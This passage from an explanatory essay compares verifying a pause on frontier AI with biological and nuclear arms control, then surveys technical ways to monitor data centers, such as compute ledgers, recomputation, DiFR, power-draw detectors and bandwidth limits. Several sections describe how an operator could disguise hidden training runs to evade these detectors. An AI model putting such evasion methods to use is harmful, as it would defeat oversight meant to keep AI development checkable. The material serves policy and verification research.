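| Visible inputs | Natural strains, nutrients, fermenters sold by many firms | Advanced chips from a few makers, a great deal of electricity | AI |
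| Traces of forbidden work | Spores and infected people | Computer records that the owner controls | Biology |
| Value of a small secret program | Could kill many people, but adds little to a nuclear arsenal | Small at present, rising as methods improve | AI, for now |

AI is easier to check than biological weapons, mainly because of its size and inputs. Bacchus cost less than many houses, and no satellite could have identified it. Even Biopreparat's big plants looked like drug factories, and some of them did make drugs. Outsiders can find a frontier data center by its power use and chip orders and then estimate its capabilities, but biological weapons inspectors have never had a comparable starting point.

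Inspectors who got inside would face much the same difficulty in both fields. Lewis recalls that early efforts to control germ weapons even considered restrictions on breweries. The Georgetown Security Studies Review gives three reasons why visits to biological laboratories prove so little. The work often looks exactly like legitimate research, it involves trade secrets, and the staff can clean up beforehand. All three apply to a data center, where cleaning up is easier because a company can switch its chips from forbidden training to serving customers in minutes and has no equipment to decontaminate. An accident at a data center also wouldn't leave a trail of victims downwind that researchers could map 13 years later.

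Guessing from outside is also risky. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to show weapons work. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American claim concerned an ingredient of nerve gas, and nobody ever confirmed it. Acting on a false alarm about a data center could go just as badly.

The value of a small secret program is the hardest feature to judge. A country with nuclear weapons gains little from a hidden stock of germs, and only by using them, which may reveal that it had them. At present a small hidden AI project is probably worth even less, because frontier training takes so much computing. But a large one that succeeded could be decisive, and its owner could benefit without a rival noticing, by using the model to speed up further research. If academic-sized machines become able to train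 dangerous models, as Astral Codex Ten expects, AI will lose the large scale that makes it easier to check than biology today.

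## Why inspected agreements are rare and what inspectors have found

In 2001 American officials rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that inspectors would miss a determined cheat and would see too many secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory from these two objections. It argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race.

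Coe and Vaynman's theory addresses why states so seldom agree to limit their arms and let inspectors check. Military spending took up about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, much of it to keep level with rivals who were doing the same. Two rivals who agreed to arm less could be just as evenly matched, and richer. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, so the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, doesn't fully explain why such agreements are rare.

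### A floor and a ceiling

An inspection agreement has to let a rival see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. How much the rival can already see from outside, with satellites and spies, also matters.

| Order of the marks, from left to right | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, outside view | A deal without inspectors | Battleships in the 1920s |
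| Outside view, floor, ceiling | A deal with inspectors | Intermediate-range missiles in 1987 |
| Outside view, ceiling, floor | No deal | Armies and air forces in the 1920s and 1930s |

Inspectors need more access when weapons are small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian goods. States will accept less access where the same buildings hold other secrets. To check a ban on making bomb material, for example, inspectors would visit a few large, slow, conspicuous plants. If the ban were on turning that material into bombs, they would have to search many military bases for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

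In the model, one state might arm secretly while the other watches. A deal without inspectors is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the rival notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, S the total value the deal creates, G the cheat's gain from becoming armed, k the cost of trying, and δ a discount on the future. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose. In a made-up example, S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5, and periods are so short that δ is nearly 1. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the rival needs a 22 percent chance of noticing the attempt. Doubling the chance of success to 20 percent raises the requirement to 63 percent.

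Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some deal would always be possible, even if cheating were very tempting and the response to it slow. With perfect monitoring, a side that cheated would face the same reaction as it would without a deal, and until then both sides would save the money they would have spent on arming. This is less reassuring for a mutual pause on AI, because the side that complied would have stopped its own work and would need time to restart. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that inspectors cost almost nothing and that the main drawback of inspection is the secrets it exposes, while Gan assumes the reverse. Inspecting AI would probably be expensive and also expose secrets.

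### Battleships, missiles and the objections

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing in Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

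The Cold War followed much the same pattern. A 1951 CIA report said that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, and by then the silos could be counted by satellite.

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to verify because they rode on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had access to its most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed in 1987 after narrowing the inspections. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections more to save the military from embarrassment than to protect it from danger.

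Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off came up in some very expensive rivalries, but other things were also going wrong in them, so the figure doesn't mean that the trade-off caused 40 percent of all arming. Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics, and Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy precisely because the other side won't accept enough inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), her book argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible.

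The history of test bans supports the critics on timing, because political will decided when governments stopped testing. But the trade-off explains better than politics does why governments limited some weapons and not others, and why they accepted inspectors in so few places.

### What missile inspectors counted

| Treaty | In force | What it limited | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1988–2019 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Up to 185 short-notice visits by each side over 13 years, plus a permanent watch on one factory in each country |
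| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | Twelve kinds; more than 600 American visits and more than 400 Russian |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Up to 18 visits a year by each side; 328 in all, none after March 2020 |

Under the INF treaty, inspectors first checked each side's list of missiles and bases, then watched 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles being destroyed. The hardest site to inspect was a factory at Votkinsk that had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate. They could scan a departing missile to see whether it was the banned type without learning how the permitted one worked.

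New START's inspectors counted warheads. On arriving at a missile base, they learned how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry and chose one missile to open. The hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them but not study their designs. If the hosts said a covered object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

A few such visits are enough to catch large-scale cheating, but not small-scale. Suppose inspectors open ten randomly chosen missiles a year. If one missile in 20 carries extra warheads, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If one in five does, the chance is 89 percent. For two countries with well over a thousand warheads each, this is good enough, because a few dozen extra warheads would change little.

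Baker finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START systems. The worst known violation of the three treaties was a Russian cruise missile that broke the INF ban, which American intelligence detected years after INF inspections ended in 2001. Officials were concerned by about 2011, but the United States made no formal accusation until 2014 and stayed in the treaty until 2019. This slow response fits the argument of the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP 2026).

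### An offer to keep New START's limits

New START was already running without inspectors when it ended. Inspectors stopped traveling during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. American estimates then became less exact. In a report on 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year, but was still highly confident that there had been no large breach.

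On September 22, 2025, President Putin made a conditional pledge much like those of the AI companies. He said Russia would observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*). The offer included no verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

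New START expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START deployment* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported this as a rejection. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but Washington did not. On February 11, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

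The pledge still stands without an answer, but relations have not improved. In July, a Russian deputy foreign minister accused Washington of choosing an arms race, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). In late October, Balzer argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the administration would be right to put more warheads on its missiles, which suggests that it had not openly started. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Asked by an audience in Doha on December 5, Lavrov doubted that returning to expired agreements such as New START would be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).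 He said that Russia must also consider British and French weapons.

Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, thinks that ignoring the offer offended Moscow more than a flat refusal would have. He proposes a narrower pledge, under which the United States, Russia and China would each stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. None would have to dismantle anything, because the latest totals are about 659 for the United States, 540 for Russia and 492 for China, and China would reach only about 642 if it filled every silo. Each country could count the others' missiles and bombers by satellite, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, checking the limit requires less transparency than already exists without inspections. However, each country could still put more warheads on the missiles it has.

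### Matching inspections to the time needed for a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from their civilian reactors and fuel plants. Governments declare the material they hold, and inspectors weigh and sample it, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras.

Two numbers determine how thoroughly nuclear inspectors check. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a country could use to make one bomb, allowing for waste. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, which depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts.

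| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

Critics have long said that the significant quantities are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium and a skilled designer needs less. Measurement error is a separate problem at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error.

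An AI agreement would need equivalents of both numbers, specifying how much computing could train a forbidden model and how long the training would take. Gan's response window is in effect a timeliness goal, but it shrinks during a pause. The IAEA's 8 kilograms is based on physics that doesn't change, whereas negotiators of an AI agreement would have to keep revising their computing figure as training methods improved, and any government that disliked the new figure could hold up the revision.

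### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and regularly admitted IAEA inspectors to its research center at Tuwaitha. The inspectors checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, thousands of people were working on a secret bomb program in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Inspectors had little practical power to visit places Iraq had not declared.

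The program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections. One early clue was traces of enriched uranium on the clothing of foreign hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military site with huge magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September inspectors seized documents about bomb design, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days.

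Another Iraqi plan stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from fuel that the IAEA was checking and to build one bomb within months. Inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have finished the extraction between visits if the Gulf War had not interrupted the work.

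Baker writes that the older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that the shock of Iraq led governments to strengthen them. In 1992 the IAEA applied this closer scrutiny to North Korea, where samples contradicted the government's account of how often it had separated plutonium. North Korea refused further access, eventually left the treaty and built bombs. Since 1997, countries have been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare related research and equipment factories as well as nuclear material. Inspectors may also visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs for stray particles. More than 140 countries have a protocol in force, but it is voluntary. Even under this strongest system, the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to decide where to look.

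The later inspections in Iraq show the other half of the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programs and also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

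Coe and Vaynman think that full inspections would have prevented the war if Saddam could have accepted them safely. They may be too confident. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that disarming alone would not get sanctions lifted, so Iraq had reason to doubt that it would gain anything by being open.

### An inspector in a data center

A data center holds three kinds of secrets worth stealing. The first is the code and records that show how the company trains its models, which are most of what a rival would need to copy the method. The second is the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, and anyone who copies those has the model. The third is the layout of the power supply, cooling and network, which a saboteur could use to decide where to attack.

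Missile inspectors had an easier problem. They could count warheads under a cover because the treaty limited the number and the secret was the design. In a data center, inspectors need to check the secret work itself. Leaks would also shorten the time available to respond to a breakout. Gan's follower already gets most of its early progress from the leader's knowledge, and a careless or dishonest inspection team would pass on more of it.

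Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for limiting it. The two features that matter most are whether outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to look more closely, and when the technology is deeply integrated, closer inspection reveals more. AI is deeply integrated, and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish.

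Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could report only whether a country is complying. But the UN's inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, and the CIA still infiltrated them. Private ownership may help more, because inspections are safer when companies own the sites and the sites have no role in national security. Many AI data centers meet both conditions today, but this becomes less true as armed forces and spy agencies run their own work on the same chips. Governments could move that work to separate buildings and keep inspectors out of them, but those buildings would then be the obvious place to cheat.

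Baker is more hopeful. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so disclosing the location of data centers should be acceptable. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting large AI facilities would be at or below what countries already accept for nuclear safeguards. This optimism depends on preparation, above all on methods of checking chips that protect the owner's data. Without such methods, countries could easily be unwilling to accept even the minimum inspection that verification requires. Baker also notes that governments currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security, and so may tolerate less intrusion for it.

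### Sabotage in place of inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a form of restraint that does not require states to agree to it. They argue that if a state seems about to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat should discourage states from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could begin with covert tampering in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies or missile strikes on data centers. The paper suggests building data centers far from cities to limit casualties.

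Sabotage still requires detection. Before a dangerous project succeeds, the attacker has to know that it exists, where its computers are and how close it is to success. In Gan's example, if a caught cheat only faces a race, worth 1.0 to it, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of detection in time. If sabotage reduced the cheat's payoff to zero, a 22 percent chance would be enough. But if sabotage only set the project back and left the cheat with 2.3, close to the 2.5 from cooperating, deterrence would require a 78 percent chance. Quiet sabotage, the easiest kind to carry out, is a poor deterrent by this measure, although repeated attacks might still delay a project long enough to matter.

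Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states can't see one another's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. They could miss an advance that needed few chips, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Analysts at RAND have warned that a missile strike on a nuclear power's data center could start a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that large AI projects employ many people and leak, so spies can follow them reasonably well, and that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge. Their reply is plausible for today's frontier companies but weaker for a secret government project designed to keep spies out.

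Sabotage would also make governments less willing to accept inspections. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, worked because its makers knew how the plant's machines were arranged. A government that expects such attacks has good reason to restrict inspectors' access to its data centers.

Bombing has had similar effects. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was subject to IAEA inspection, and Iraq then began the secret enrichment program that inspectors missed for a decade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or roughly ten significant quantities.

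## Checking what declared data centers are doing

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center, but they can't see what the chips are computing. To find out, they need measurements or records that don't reveal the owner's model, training methods or customer data. Engineers have proposed several ways to get this evidence and have tried a few on small numbers of chips.

### What a monitor would have to show

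If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, monitors have to show that no such run took place on the declared chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of what other agreements might require. A company might have to prove that certain chips do only inference, which means running finished models, not training them. It might also have to prove that the model on those chips is a specific one that passed agreed tests, even when only the company's own researchers use it, or that a training run is following agreed code and data.

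Proof that chips run only inference is less reassuring than it was a few years ago, when serving a chatbot to customers earned a company money but didn't improve the chatbot. Today the company can use thousands of copies of its best model to work on designing the next one, and monitoring those chips would show only inference. Training also now includes a great deal of inference, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the ones that worked. A data center could therefore pass an inference-only check while doing much of a company's AI research.

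*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favors an international halt. Cankaya expects that neither total training compute nor the split between training and inference will reveal enough. One of Cankaya's sample rules would require a company to get approval for each AI system before using it, even internally. Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model to improve its successors, depends on the same kind of check, because somebody has to know which model the company's research agents are running.

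Knowing which model is running doesn't show what it is being used for, and Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for forbidden work. A model debugging a customer's website looks the same from outside as when it debugs a training program, so a monitor would have to examine the requests to tell the difference. Biological weapons inspectors would also have trouble determining purpose, but AI monitors are somewhat better off because a data center can keep complete records of its users' requests, and software in a sealed facility could check those records without showing them to a foreign inspector.

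### A ledger of chip-hours

Inspectors would first visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya doubts that seals alone would stop a capable state and wants guards or continuous monitoring as well.

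Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer for a chip that had moved. Scher and Thiergart expect that making this method secure would require better-protected chips than those now in use.

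The number of chips in a data center limits how many chip-hours of work it can do in a given period. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a ledger of which chips each job used and for how long. Monitors check the entries, then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A US executive order temporarily used this number as a reporting threshold, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, recall. The number of hours that a forbidden run needs is

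chip-hours = 10^26 / (top speed in operations per second × share of top speed achieved × 3,600)

Kimpson and colleagues give the top speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Signal65's *Dell PowerEdge XE9680 H200 Cluster with Dell 400GbE Networking* (2025) gives 1,979 trillion for the newer H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit. A data center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year.

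| Chip | Share of top speed achieved | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Share of a year's hours on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 40% | 223 million | 25.4% |
| A100, 16-bit | 100% | 89 million | 10.2% |
| H200, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | 4.0% |
| H200, 8-bit | 100% | 14 million | 1.6% |

Real training runs fall well short of top speed, but a careful monitor would use the 100 percent rows, because nobody can be sure how good a cheater's engineers are. A ledger that accounts for 95 percent of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H200s leaves 44 million unexplained, enough for three forbidden runs at top speed or one at 40 percent. The missing hours needn't come in a conspicuous block, since one run at top speed takes 14 million chip-hours, which about 1,600 chips could supply by running all year.

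For a given type of chip, the tolerance is a fixed number of chip-hours, so it is a smaller percentage of the total when a country has more chips. With a million H200s, the monitor would have to account for all but 0.16 percent of the chip-hours in a year. Faster chips also reduce the number of chip-hours that can go unexplained.

### Rerunning a sample

An operator could record a secret training run in the ledger as serving customers. Recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the reported work, can catch this. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables turn the data entering and leaving the chips into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The monitor receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a facility with no outside connection.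 Computers there check that the data fits the hashes, rerun the work and report only whether the result agrees with the ledger.

Checking a small random sample of records can be enough to catch misreporting. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. The probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of false records and k is the number of checks. For the 1.6 percent in the H200 example, about 200 checks would give the same probability, provided that every record covers the same number of chip-hours and that a false record always fails the check.

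A monitor who insisted on exact matches would accuse honest operators too, because the same computation can give different results. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one minute to the next, which changes the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next word, and gave 80 different answers.

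DiFR (for "divergence from reference") deals with this by removing the deliberate randomness and measuring the differences that remain. A language model usually picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, but anyone who has the random number generator's seed can reproduce its output. The provider uses an agreed seed. The monitor then runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have picked at each position. The score at each position is the margin by which the monitor's token beats the provider's, or zero if they match. Rounding errors produce a few small margins, while a different model produces more and larger ones.

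On models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had swapped the model for a less precise version that stores its numbers in 4 bits. A subtler shortcut, compressing only the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider does no extra work, and a monitor can process a finished text several times faster than the provider generated it. If the provider also sends small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, the 4-bit version can be detected from two tokens.

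When the researchers pooled results from two kinds of chip, the basic score for the 30-billion-parameter model couldn't reliably detect a slight change in how randomly the model picked its words. It also missed a bug that mildly corrupted 1 percent of the choices. Scoring rules that gave more weight to rare large errors fixed this. However, one legitimate piece of software differed from the reference about as much as the memory-saving trick did, so the parties to an agreement would have to agree in advance on which software counts as legitimate. The tests also imitated careless or stingy providers, and a state hiding a weapons-grade project would try harder to avoid detection.

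DiFR covers inference only. For training, the usual proposal is proof-of-learning, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The developer saves a copy of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between, and a monitor reruns some of the intervals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved the problem of recognizing code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

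The larger obstacle is that both governments must trust the sealed facility with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order." Cankaya proposes that several machines from different suppliers repeat each check and compare results, so that the two governments don't both have to trust any single chip.

Mathematical proofs could in principle replace the facility. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. For a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, this would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving, according to an estimate cited by Karvonen and colleagues. The estimate comes from *TOPLOC* (2025), in which Ong and colleagues present another method of checking inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proving time from minutes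 to milliseconds by using statistical differences between models, but it assumes the model was trained correctly and doesn't cover training. According to *OVIG* (2026), proofs still require too much computation for routine large-scale training.

### What the power supply reveals

Recomputation checks only the jobs listed in the ledger, so it can't reveal a job that the operator left out. Measuring electricity use might, because every operation uses electricity and a monitor can put a meter on the power cable without the operator's help.

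Power use also rises and falls with each round of training, as the chips calculate, exchange results and update the model. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their software distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then disguised the training in four ways. A diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on to the model, evaded the detector between 12 and 52 percent of the time, until they added a rule that raised detection to at least 98 percent.

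Chips also report their own power use and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training with 98 percent accuracy without slowing the chips, but detection fell to as little as 43 percent when the training was disguised most effectively. An operator who controls the chip can also falsify its readings, but can't falsify those from an outside probe.

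These detectors learn from examples of training, so a new disguise may fool them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that didn't resemble it. On one H200, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

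That false-alarm rate would be unworkable in a large data center. If each of 100,000 chips had its own detector and produced an alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 alarms an hour. The true rate may be much lower, since a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but it would have to be many thousands of times lower to be workable. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and served a model for less than half an hour. A real data center serves many models at varying loads, and the monitor would need recordings of all of them.

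A cheat would also target the recordings that set the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings made the detector completely miss one kind of hidden training. It still flagged ordinary training more than 99 percent of the time, so an inspector who tested it only on ordinary training would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson didn't test the diluted training that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect.

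A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than one per chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and wrote software that follows the rhythm of training even as it speeds up and slows down. The software caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings by greatly varying the amount of work in each round. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of these disguised runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. In the ledger example, a forbidden run on H200s would therefore need between 27 and 52 million chip-hours instead of 14 million.

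The building meter's false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent over a day, so an honest data center would have about a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is far fewer than 11,000 an hour, but 100 data centers would together produce about one every ten days, too many for a government to treat each as a breach. Cankaya points out that a failed check may come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so the parties would need an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more, that reliably ends in a verdict. The building meter's data all came from a model of a data center, and no one has yet repeated the test on a real one.

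Power readings are a much worse guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy an A100 uses per operation and found that it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. An operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible, claim that it took more, and use the difference for other work. The study gives the hidden work that a meter can't rule out as a share of the chip's maximum output in the declared format. The last column applies those shares to 100,000 A100s over a year, which goes beyond what the study shows.

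| What the monitor knows | Hidden work it can't rule out | Equivalent in runs of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | Up to 116% (an actual attack hid 41%) | Up to 11 (4) |
| Also the true energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | Up to 34% | 3 |
| Also that hidden work resembles real AI models | Up to 7.1% | 0.7 |
| Also that the chip was never cold or idle | Up to 5.9% | 0.6 |

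The first figure exceeds 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. Only the limits in the last two rows are low enough to exclude a forbidden run, and they depend on assumptions about what the cheat is doing. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the monitor also knows how fast the chip's clock was running; otherwise the limit stays near 100 percent. No method of reading the clock speed is ready for use. If the last row's 5.9 percent also held for H200s, it would not exclude a forbidden run, because a run on those chips would need less than that share of the year.

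### Network taps and narrow connections

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without disturbing it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost. Taps on the much busier optical cables between the chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of capturing all of it. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The short copper cables inside a rack are the hardest to tap. Cankaya expects the devices to take at least a year to reach production.

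Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway for the edge of the building to keep the results of secret work from getting out. An operator could try to smuggle results out in the exact timing of messages or in unused parts of the address labels, so the gateway evens out the timing and rewrites the labels, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. A splitter on the monitor's line lets the operator see that only hashes go out. A demonstration model would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that guards keep anyone from adding another cable or a radio, and that the operator stores all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

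This works best when the secret result is large. The weights of a frontier model take up so much space that they would be hard to leak through the few gaps that remain. But an idea for a better training method may fit in a paragraph, and if AI models are doing the research, much of a secret project's output would be ideas.

Monitors could also limit how fast data moves between chips instead of recording the traffic. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips used to answer questions, which send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

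For example, suppose a group sends out 100,000 tokens per second at about 200 bytes each, including packaging, for a total of 20 megabytes per second. If several groups tried to train a trillion-parameter model together, each would have to send an adjustment for every parameter in every round, which is 2 terabytes at two bytes per adjustment. Over the same connection, one round would take 28 hours, and training needs many thousands of rounds. A group of 128 H200s working alone would need more than 12 years at top speed to reach 10^26 operations.

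Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits would require only minor changes to existing equipment and physical access, but no access to the operator's code. This makes them one of the more practical ideas for enforcing a ban on large training runs. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limits less effective. The limits also wouldn't stop a model from doing AI research on an approved group of chips, since inference for research needs no more bandwidth than inference for customer service.

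### Trusting the chips themselves

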